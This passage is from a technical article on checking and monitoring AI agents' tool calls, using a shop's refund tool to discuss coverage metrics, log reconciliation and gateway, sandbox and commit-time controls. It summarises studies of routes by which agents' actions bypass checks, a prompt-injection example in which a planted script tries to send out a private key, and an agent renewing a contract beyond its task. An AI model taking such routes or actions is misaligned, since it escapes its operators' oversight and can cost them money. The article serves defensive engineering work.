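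If several servers hold copies of the policy, the test should call each of them. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, all 225 calls failed as intended when every policy engine had received the notice that permission was withdrawn. When the researchers cut off updates to one engine, it allowed a call that changed a file, while another engine correctly denied its call.

The shop's wrapper would still pay if someone withdrew the permission in the few milliseconds between the decision and the payment request. Closing this gap requires another check at the moment of commitment, as *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes. A team that accepts the gap should write a test that allows for it, so that nobody mistakes a passing test for a guarantee.

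### Denied and allowed calls at the same time

Calls that behave correctly one at a time can interfere when they overlap. If the wrapper keeps the current user or the latest decision in a shared variable, one customer's approval could release another customer's refund. To check for this, the test can start 50 allowed and 50 forbidden refunds at once, each for a different amount so that any forbidden refund that gets through can be identified. The provider's list of refunds must then contain exactly the 50 allowed ones.

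Shared limits need a similar test. If the daily budget is $1,000 and the test sends 20 simultaneous requests for $90 each, the provider should receive 11 of them, totaling $990. If it receives more, the wrapper isn't checking and reducing the budget in one step.

If the framework can pause for approval, the test result also depends on which step each action is in. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval and up to three actions. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions in later steps ran during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval on the same branch. A test that puts the approval and an independent action in successive steps would therefore pass and miss the problem.

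### Zero failures is not a failure rate

Concurrency faults may appear only in some runs, so the test needs many runs. If a fault occurs in a share *q* of runs, independently, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. In Khan's example, 100 runs miss a fault that occurs in 3% of runs 4.8% of the time. Even 300 runs with no failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, by the 95% interval Khan uses.

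The same arithmetic doesn't work for the 144 cases. Zero failures in 144 random trials would suggest a failure rate below about 2.5%, but a developer chose these cases rather than drawing them at random from the calls the shop will receive. Mellafe Zuvic likewise chose the 48 calls that ScopeGate refused. Running the 144 cases a thousand times would add little, because most of them do the same thing every time.

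The cases also cover only the four routes listed. An administrator's script that starts the same tools is a fifth route and would need 36 more cases. Until the shop adds them, the script could bypass the check, as CONTINUITY's deliberately unmediated route did, and no test would fail. A list of the tools, routes and outcomes covered describes a passing suite more accurately than a percentage of safety.

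## How would you know in production that a tool is unprotected?

Tests before release cover only the tools and routes that somebody listed. In production, an engineer may rerun an old script or a forgotten monthly job may run, and either could pay refunds without a check. The shop can find such routes by comparing the payment provider's refunds with the decisions from its own check. This won't stop the first unchecked refund, but it can reveal the gap before there are hundreds.

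### Three records of one refund

A checked refund should leave three records:

| Record | Who or what writes it | Entry for Ana's 80-dollar refund |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The check, or the policy service behind it | Ana may receive 80 dollars for order 1182: allow |
| Execution | The program that runs the tool | `issue_refund` sent the request and received a success reply |
| Effect | The affected system, here the payment provider | 80 dollars went to Ana's card |

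A denied refund leaves only a decision record. If the original `bulk_refund` pays fifty customers, the provider records fifty effects and the harness probably records one execution, but there is no decision record. An engineer's script may leave only effect records.

To compare the records, the shop needs an identifier that appears in all three. The identifier on the model's tool call is a poor choice because a batch of fifty refunds has a single tool call, and call identifiers may not be unique. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, tested an agent runtime with duplicate identifiers and got two results that shared one identifier. The wrapper should instead create a new reference for each refund, write it to the decision and execution records, and attach it to the payment request if the provider has a field for it. An idempotency key can serve as the reference because it stays the same when the wrapper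 retries a request.

The shop can then take each refund in the provider's list and look for the other two records:

```
def classify(effect, runs, decisions):
    run = runs.get(effect.ref)
    decision = decisions.get(effect.ref)
    if run is None:
        return "no execution record"
    if decision is None:
        return "no decision"
    if decision.answer != "allow":
        return "paid despite a denial"
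    if decision.sequence > run.start_sequence:
        return "decided too late"
    if decision.actor != run.actor or decision.action != effect.action:
        return "decision for something else"
    return "covered"
```

Here `action` contains the operation, recipient and amount. The provider doesn't know who was signed in, so the function compares the actors in the shop's two records. The sequence numbers come from a counter in the application. The wrapper shown earlier logs only the result of a payment. It would also have to log the start to show whether the payment came before the decision.

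### Tool coverage and execution coverage

Two measures summarize the comparison:

> tool coverage = callable tools with a check ÷ all callable tools
>
> execution coverage = executed actions with a matching earlier allow ÷ all executed actions

A team needs both tool coverage and execution coverage. It can calculate tool coverage before any customer uses the agent, and the figure includes tools that nobody has used yet. But tool coverage gives a tool that shows product photos the same weight as one that pays refunds. Execution coverage reflects actual use, but an unprotected tool doesn't lower it until somebody calls that tool.

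Suppose the payment provider logs 10,000 refunds in a month. The application logs 9,940 of them, and 9,900 have a matching allow decision. Execution coverage then depends on whose list the shop uses:

| Source of the total | Calculation | Execution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper's log | 9,900 ÷ 9,900 | 100% |
| The application's log | 9,900 ÷ 9,940 | 99.6% |
| The provider's log | 9,900 ÷ 10,000 | 99.0% |

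Forty refunds ran without a decision, and another sixty came through a route the application didn't record. The wrapper's log shows 100% coverage no matter how many refunds bypass the wrapper, because code that skips the wrapper also skips its log. The shop must therefore get the total number of refunds from a source outside the code it is measuring.

Other protected operations have outside records too. A database can keep its own audit log of changed customer records, a mail service logs deliveries, and an operating system can log the programs it starts. Filtering such a log to the agent's own account could hide the actions of an unchecked script, which may use a different account. The sixty will also include refunds that staff issue by hand on the provider's website, which the shop should label rather than leave out.

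These percentages count a $5 refund the same as a $5,000 one. If the 9,900 checked refunds averaged $40 and the 100 unchecked ones averaged $5,000, the check covered 99% of the refunds but only 44% of the money.

### Coverage by route

The 99.0% is also an average over very different routes. The month's refunds might break down like this:

| Route | Refunds in the provider's log | With a matching allow | Coverage |
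|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, through `issue_refund` | 9,300 | 9,300 | 100% |
| Resumed sessions | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| `bulk_refund` | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| No execution record | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Administrator's script | 0 | 0 | No data |

Yu argues for this kind of breakdown, saying that a permission gate must report which paths to an effect it checks. An agent may be able to make the same change with a built-in file tool, a shell command, a plugin, an alias or an MCP service, and these may pass through different checks. A path with no traffic should appear as "no data", since 100% would suggest that somebody had seen the check work there.

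Yu tested Metis's own gate on five routes, with one authorized and one unauthorized action on each. All ten decisions were correct, but Yu didn't run the actions, so the test doesn't show whether a denial would have stopped them. In a separate test, a tool made a change and then failed, and the change remained. The execution record for such a call contains an error, which an analyst could easily take to mean that nothing changed.

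Many companies probably couldn't produce a table like this one. In an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The survey appears to come from Illumio, whose vice president discusses the results in the article. Illumio is a security company, so it has an interest in showing that companies lack control.

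The 49% may well be too high, because respondents assessed themselves. A company that trusts its application's log could honestly answer yes while missing the sixty refunds. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a similar gap in a survey sponsored by Cequence, another security vendor. Of the 202 leaders surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it.

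### What current standards and products record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records a timed operation as a span, and all the spans from one request share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. It recommends recording the tool's name and, where available, the call identifier. Recording the arguments and results is optional.

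The span has no field for whether a check allowed the call, so an application can follow the convention completely and still leave no record of the decision. OpenTelemetry also encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover, and a developer who leaves the check out of a tool may well leave out the span too.

These conventions may still change. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of August 21 they were marked "Development" and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

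Kube Agentic Networking's proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* would add the missing fields for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers. One field would record whether a call was allowed or denied, and another whether the check itself worked. An allowed call with a failed check would reveal that the check failed open. A third field would mark built-in behavior, such as denying a call because no rule allowed it.

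In the proposal's example, an agent asks to delete a customer's data and a gateway refuses. One trace identifier links the model's request, the tool call, the gateway and the denial. The agent's span for the tool call still has the status "OK", so counting every "OK" tool call as an executed action would include a deletion that never happened.

Microsoft has an OpenTelemetry package that places each guardrail evaluation under the span of the operation it protects. You could find unchecked calls by searching for tool spans with no evaluation under them, but this would miss calls to tools that have no span.

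Open Policy Agent (OPA), the policy engine for the Rego language, can log each query with its input, result, time and policy version. OPA's *Decision Logs* also lists a unique decision identifier, which the engine returns to the application and the wrapper can copy into the execution record. The log records OPA's decisions but doesn't show whether the application enforced them.

Some coding agents already link each tool execution to the decision that allowed it. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex logs decisions and results as separate events and links each result to its decision. Anthropic documents a similar decision event for Claude Code, which records whether the approval came from a setting, a hook or the user. Claude Code's result event repeats the decision and its source, so an analyst can see them alongside the result. But the agent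 writes all these records itself, so a separate record of the tool's effect is still needed.

### Origin's comparison of agent logs

In an August 2026 study called *Mind the Gap*, Tyler Holmwood of the security company Origin measured how well such logs match what a computer actually does. The study is unrelated to the earlier paper of the same name about changes between check and use. Holmwood ran Claude Code on Windows and recorded the network traffic between the agent and the model, the agent's own OpenTelemetry events, and the programs that the operating system started.

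The traffic and the telemetry both contain the tool-call identifier, so their records can be matched. The operating system's log doesn't contain it, so Holmwood put a marker in the text of each command to match log entries to tool calls. The shop's reference in the payment request can be used to match that request to its tool call.

All three logs showed that an ordinary command had run. The telemetry contained the command the model had requested, but the operating system recorded a longer script that Claude Code had built around it. That script also wrote a file. In another run, 27 programs started without any matching entry in the traffic or telemetry. One was part of the test. Claude Code had started the other 26 without a request from the model, including version-control commands and a search for other editors on the machine. Holmwood also gave the agent a tool that did nothing except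 report success, and the telemetry recorded a success.

The 26 programs look like housekeeping, and Holmwood concedes that it may be wrong to treat them as tool calls. They would still lower an execution coverage figure based on the operating system's log, because each ran without a recorded decision. A team therefore has to define which events count as protected operations before using such a log. The log is also noisy, with about 900 process events in a session that made one tool call. The provider's list of refunds is much easier to use because every entry is an effect that the shop wants to control.

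The study covers one coding agent on one operating system, and Holmwood designed the cases to make the logs differ. The study shows that the logs can differ but doesn't measure how often they do in normal use.

### False gaps

A refund may have no decision record even if it was checked, because many telemetry systems save money by sampling, or keeping only some records. If the shop keeps a random 10% of its decision records and compares them with all refunds, coverage appears to be about 10% even if every refund was checked. Keeping every record for 10% of requests would give a fairer average, but a single unchecked refund would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed. It is better to exempt protected operations from sampling.

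Systems also lose records. Open Policy Agent drops decision records above a rate limit if one is set. Users can also write rules that drop records, and one example in the documentation drops the record of every allowed request to a particular service. If the shop copied that example for refunds, it would have no records of allowed refunds, so its measured coverage would be zero even if every check worked.

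Numbering records in sequence makes losses easier to detect, because a lost record leaves a gap. Claude Code numbers its events this way. The pattern of missing records also helps, because random losses affect every tool, while a missing check affects every call on one route. If the shop normally loses one decision record in 10,000, the chance of losing two or more of the 40 for `bulk_refund` is about 1 in 130,000. This assumes that losses are independent. Often they aren't, because an outage can lose many records at once, so it helps to check whether other tools lost records in the same few minutes.

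Retries create a different kind of false gap. If the first request times out, the application may record two executions for one decision and one payment. Matching records on the idempotency key avoids this. But if the model retries with a different amount, the retry is a new action and needs its own decision. Kube Agentic Networking notes that agents often change the arguments on a retry, and recommends linking the attempts with a common trace identifier, which helps an investigator follow what happened.

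A refund can also appear to come before its own decision if the provider's clock runs two seconds slow. The application's counter avoids this because it orders the decision and the request without using clocks. Records can arrive late because OPA holds them and retries when the receiving server fails, so the shop should wait, perhaps an hour, before classifying a refund.

### Hidden gaps

Log-only mode can hide a gap. The policy service records an allow for every permitted refund, so coverage can be 100% even though a denial wouldn't stop a refund. A refund issued after a denial would reveal the problem, but a month may pass without any denials. Each decision record should therefore include whether the policy was being enforced. The shop can also test the check occasionally by requesting a forbidden refund, such as 101 dollars on a test order, to a card it owns so that the money stays with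 the shop if the check fails.

It is also easy to miss a decision that was made for different arguments than the ones the tool ran with. If the shop matched records by reference alone, an approval for 90 dollars would appear to cover a payment of 110, so `classify` compares the action too. The shop also has to count each allow decision only once, or one approval for a batch could appear to cover fifty payments.

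Even a true 100% doesn't rule out a wrong check, such as a policy whose limit is too high.

### The privacy cost of logging arguments

To compare arguments, the shop has to record them, and they contain customers' names, card references and amounts. An email tool's arguments may include entire emails. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments and results may be sensitive and leaves them out by default. When prompts and model output in production are sensitive, it recommends storing them separately with their own access controls and keeping only a reference in the telemetry. Open Policy Agent can erase or replace chosen fields before it sends a record, and it lists the changed fields in that record.

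If the shop erases the recipient, it can no longer check that the money went to the approved person. To avoid this, the wrapper can log a digest of the recipient and amount, and the shop can later compute the same digest from the provider's list. The wrapper and the shop must format the values the same way, for example with amounts in cents.

An ordinary digest doesn't conceal much when there are few possible values. There are only 10,000 whole-cent amounts up to 100 dollars, so anyone with the log could try them all. A digest that also depends on a secret key prevents this, but any digest shows only that two values differ, not how. A sensible compromise is to keep the amount readable in the log and use the keyed digest only for the recipient.

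### When to alert and when to disable the tool

A fall in the overall percentage is a poor trigger for action, because 99.0% could mean a hundred lost log entries or a hundred unchecked payments. The response should depend on what the comparison found:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A refund went out after a denial | The code ignores the decision, or the policy is in log-only mode | Disable the tool immediately |
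| One route has executions but no decisions | A missing check | Disable the tool if its effects are hard to reverse; otherwise alert its owner |
| The provider lists refunds that the application never recorded | An unknown route, or staff working by hand | Alert; replace the provider key if nobody can explain them within a few hours |
| Decisions are missing for many tools at once | Lost records | Alert whoever runs the logging, and leave the tools on |
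| A new tool has no check and no executions yet | A check that somebody forgot | Keep the tool off until it has one |

Disabling a tool may not stop every call to it. If the shop removes `bulk_refund` from the registry, the model can't call it, but a scheduled job that imports the function still can. Replacing the provider key stops every route that relies on the old key. It also stops legitimate refunds until the wrapper has the new key, which seems acceptable when money is leaving by an unknown route. For a tool that locks accounts after a suspected theft, disabling it may do more harm than the missing check, so an alert is the better response.

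The shop also has to decide how often to compare the records. Suppose a forgotten job pays out 20 unchecked refunds an hour, at $200 each. If the shop compares the records hourly, after waiting an hour for late ones, up to $8,000 could go out before anyone receives an alert. Comparing them daily with the same wait would raise that maximum to $100,000.

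## Is it safer to move the check out of the application?

Comparing records reveals an unprotected tool only after it has paid someone, whereas a check outside the application can stop the first payment. If a single service holds the payment key and checks every refund, `bulk_refund` has to send its refunds through that service, so they are checked even if the tool's author forgot `refund_allowed`. The same applies to the nightly job and to any tool added later.

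Moving the check out of the application works only if every route to the payment provider passes through it. Developers no longer have to remember to call the check in each tool, but someone can still forget to add a network rule or delete an old copy of the key. There are fewer rules and keys to manage than calls in tools, and they change less often, but one mistake can expose every tool at once.

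Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect, and work out which of them a control can check from each position:

| Position of the control | Paths it checks, of 15 | The original `bulk_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | Pays unchecked |
| The same gateway, with other outgoing traffic blocked | 1 | Fails |
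| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | Fails |
| Inside the harness | 5 | The control may check the tool call, but not the connection the tool opens |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | The control can check the connection |

*Counts leave out paths whose outcome depends on the deployment. The last column applies the analysis to the shop.*

`bulk_refund` opens its own connection to the provider, so its refunds don't pass through a gateway for tool servers. Five of the 15 paths bypass checks placed anywhere above the kernel, the core of the operating system. They include a background process that keeps running after its tool call ends and a task that the agent gives to the system's scheduler.

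Most of these counts come from analysis. The experimental results matched the analysis but covered only four paths, with 15 actions in each run. They also show that the kernel's 13 is an upper limit. ActPlane, a real kernel-level control, checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel control checks only what its developers have written hooks for.

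### Gateways

MCP has no step for deciding whether a tool call may go ahead. Microsoft proposes to add one with its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026. The toolkit sits between the agent's MCP client and the tool servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them, then checks each call against written rules and allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also inspects the servers' responses.

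Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes several gaps in the company's policy toolkit. If an error occurs while the toolkit evaluates a policy, it denies the call. But if nobody has loaded a policy, it allows every call, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode denies calls by default. The toolkit doesn't recognize when individually allowed calls form a harmful sequence, and it only partly covers unregistered tool servers. Microsoft describes it as middleware at the application layer and recommends containers and network rules beneath it.

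Toyoda and colleagues ran the toolkit's enforcement module as a gateway. On its own, the gateway checked only calls to remote tool servers. When they also blocked direct outgoing traffic, the two direct network requests in the test failed. The shop would need the same block and would have to move refunds into a tool server behind the gateway.

An agent may also have tools that do the same job without the gateway. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a gateway with two agent runtimes whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still on. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest:

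1. A program scans the runtime's configuration and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, with none of the host's files available to it.
3. Only the gateway holds the credentials, and it adds them to a request after allowing it.

For refunds, controlling who has the credential is the best protection, as with the shared wrapper. The nightly job bypasses the gateway if it still has its own copy of the key, so the shop has to replace the key and change the job to use the gateway. The network rule is still useful in case an old key remains in a settings file.

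The gateway also has to send the request itself. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict, and the runtime then runs the tool. A tool that never calls the gateway would still run, just as `bulk_refund` does now. In the optional forwarding mode, the gateway makes the call and adds the secret, so a tool that skips the gateway can't pay because it doesn't have the secret.

*ZeroGate* (2026) recommends testing the deployment as well as the rules. An operator should try to call the protected service directly with the agent's real credentials, then stop the gateway and confirm that no other worker can still perform the operation. The shop can run these tests with a one-cent refund to its own card. The paper also warns against hiding a fallback in retry code that lets calls through when the gateway is down. An emergency route can be legitimate, but it needs its own login, a defined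 scope and a record of each use.

Long requests are another risk. Baran notes that a gateway buffers only a limited part of each request before getting a decision. A list of several thousand refunds could exceed that limit, so the gateway should reject any request it can't buffer in full.

### The operating system or sandbox

A monitor around the agent's whole environment works the same way whichever tool the agent uses. *Kairos*, published in October 2026, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with three mediated channels to the outside, for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. A tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all reach the monitor as file operations or web requests.

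For each outgoing effect, the monitor applies three tests:

1. Does one of the operator's rules forbid it? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or web address, come from a trusted source, such as the user's task?
3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the second and third answers are yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it usually holds the effect while the agent continues. Held file changes go into a separate copy of the folder, and the agent receives a stand-in response to a held request. A second language model or a person releases or discards the effect before it becomes permanent, but neither can overrule a refusal in the first test. If the agent needs the real response, for example to fetch a web page, the reviewer has to decide before the request goes out.

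Waiting provides more evidence. In the paper's example, a setup guide written by an attacker tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Such scripts are often legitimate, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent next saves a version, the script tries to send a private key to the attacker and the policy blocks the request, which gives the reviewer good reason to discard the script.

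The team tested Kairos on three benchmarks of attacks hidden in text that the agent reads:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, whose attacker adapts | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

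*Agents: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini respectively. The undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from those benchmarks' own publications.*

Holding effects preserved most of the agent's usefulness. When the monitor instead refused everything the policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. But holding can also reduce usefulness, as the fall on AgentDyn shows, because later steps may need the held result. On AgentDojo, the reviewer used 17.7% more tokens in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack. Monitoring added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request.

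These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no real boundary to monitor. An adapter passed each simulated call to Kairos, including the tool's name and arguments. In a real deployment, Kairos receives only file operations and web requests, which are harder to interpret. The percentages therefore measure how well its policy and reviewer judge named actions, and real traffic may give worse results.

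According to the paper, Kairos guarantees that no effect on files or the network leaves the virtual machine without a decision, provided the virtual machine and monitor work correctly. Whether that decision matches the user's intent is uncertain and can only be measured, because people can rarely state their intent fully in advance. The reviewer also has to read the attacker's text and may believe it. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded were aimed at tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

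A refund would reach the monitor as a web request with an amount and a recipient. If the support team asks the agent to compensate everyone in a file that the operator has declared trusted, Kairos could release a refund to someone who never placed an order. If the operator hasn't declared the file trusted, the reviewer decides whether to release the refund based on the task and the agent's activity, which may not include the order.

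A sandbox also doesn't restrict anything that runs outside it, such as a nightly job on another server. The harness may run outside it too. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines a design in which tools run in a container with no network connection, and the harness intentionally makes permitted outgoing calls from the host, where the container's restrictions don't apply. The shop could sandbox its shell tool and still have `issue_refund` run outside the sandbox. Khan adds that rules forcing network traffic through a gate don't cover files or shared memory, which need their own restrictions.

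### The system that makes the change

A manager might withdraw an approval after a gateway has allowed a refund but before the money moves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this with commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change must find a complete, current authorization for that exact change in the same step that makes it permanent.

The design checks each approval twice. In LangChain, an adapter checks it before the tool runs, using the hook that wraps each tool call. A separate ticket service checks it again inside its write transaction, a group of database steps that all take effect or all fail. If the approval records are in the same database, nobody can withdraw an approval between the second check and the write. If another service holds the records, that service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the change,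 but the reservation remains valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval.

The same approval must cover the exact change and rely on facts that still hold. For example, a manager might approve a refund for two missing items. A corrected delivery record then shows only one missing, and the manager approves a smaller refund but withdraws that approval a minute later. The first approval is still active, and the second matches the current record. A program that checks for these two conditions separately would find both, although neither approval is valid.

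Santos-Grueiro compared four designs on a browser service, a ticket service and a service that manages branches of work, with eight situations for each. That makes 96 executions, 24 for each design, half of them authorized:

| Design | Authorized changes applied | Unauthorized changes applied |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recheck of the resource before the change | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
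| Full check inside the service's write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Separate monitor, plus the full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The recheck failed nine times. Three failures happened because authority changed after the recheck ran, and the other six involved forged or missing evidence or a cancelled branch, which the recheck didn't examine. The last two designs were equally safe, so a service that performs the full check itself doesn't need the separate monitor for safety, though the monitor can refuse a call earlier and report which evidence is missing.

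In another test, five models worked on ticket tasks while scripted events changed approvals and tickets. They attempted 131 writes. The adapter and the ticket service together applied all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Some refusals were arguably unnecessary. The policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent never read caused 16 refusals.

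One scripted case closely matches `bulk_refund`. The test called the tool directly, which skipped the adapter. That left no check in the application, so only the check inside the ticket service, outside the application, stopped the write.

These tests show that a service can enforce its policy in situations the researcher chose. They don't measure how often agents act without authority, and the guarantee doesn't cover facts the policy omits or writes that bypass the service. The separate monitor added less than a millisecond on average to a path that took about 50 milliseconds. Conflicts between workers changing the same record are a bigger drawback. With 16 workers, one change succeeded each time and the other 15 failed because their authorizations applied to the old version of the record.

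The shop can't run its check inside the payment provider's database, but it could build a small refund service that checks the order and approval and records the refund in one database transaction. Only that service would hold the provider's key, and a worker in it would then send the provider exactly what the record contains. If someone withdrew the approval after the transaction but before the worker sent the request, the refund would still be sent.

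### What an outside check doesn't know

The main reason given for in-code checks was that only the application has all the facts, and Kodathala's results support it. On nine past agent failures, a version of the gateway that examined only tool-call arguments blocked four. The full version, which also verifies the user's signature on each message, blocked all nine. The first version did worse because a gateway that doesn't know who is asking has to allow a tool for everyone or for no one, though the comparison used simplified versions of competing designs.

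A simpler rule can partly replace the missing facts, but it can also block legitimate actions. In a simulated bank, Kodathala's gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% in runs without an attack. A shop that allowed refunds only to cards on a list would have similar trouble with new customers.

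OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a problem that a payment limit can't solve. An agent assigned to process invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be permitted, but the renewal is outside the agent's task and commits the company to a contract. A control at the payment system would need information about that task to stop the renewal.

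Denying a request outside the application can also leave the shop's records wrong. Suppose `issue_refund` marks an order as refunded, then sends a request that the gateway denies. Ana's account shows a refund she never received, and a second attempt fails because the order is already marked as refunded. The tool should mark the refund as pending until the request succeeds or fails.

The application could send the missing facts with each request, but then the gateway has to rely on the code it is meant to check. A faulty `bulk_refund` might attach Ben's order to Ana's refund. The gateway can more safely take the user from a signed login and look up the order in the shop's database. It then needs access to the shop's data and a copy of its refund rules, which makes it much like the refund service.

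OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives payment thresholds as an example. It also recommends enforcing authorization separately at the affected system and testing likely ways around each control. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly treats its gateway as an addition to the affected system's own authorization. OpenAI's advice favors enforcing the two original refund rules in the refund service, since it can look up the order and holds the key. The application is still the best place to decide whether a refund belongs to the agent's task and to ask a manager for approval.

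| Placement | What it knows about a refund | Routes it misses | If the check fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the application | User, order, recipient and workflow | Code that calls the provider without it | The shop's wrapper refuses; other code may not | Little delay, but every route must call it |
| Gateway | Tool, arguments and, if verified, the user | Local tools, direct connections and jobs, unless network rules and credentials stop them | Refunds stop if only the gateway has the key; some gateways allow everything when no policy is loaded | Another service to run; from under a millisecond to tens of milliseconds |
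| Sandbox with a monitor, such as Kairos | Destination and contents of the request | Harnesses and jobs outside the sandbox | Kairos treats a failed review as a refusal | About 1.2 ms per request, plus 18% to 34% more tokens in tests |
| Refund service that checks inside its transaction | User, order, approval and refund total | Code with another copy of the provider's key; direct database changes | Refuses if evidence is missing or out of date | A service to build; simultaneous changes to one order may need a retry |
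| Limit at the payment provider, if offered | Amount, card and daily total | Refunds through another provider | Depends on the provider | Little work, but it can't apply the recipient rule |
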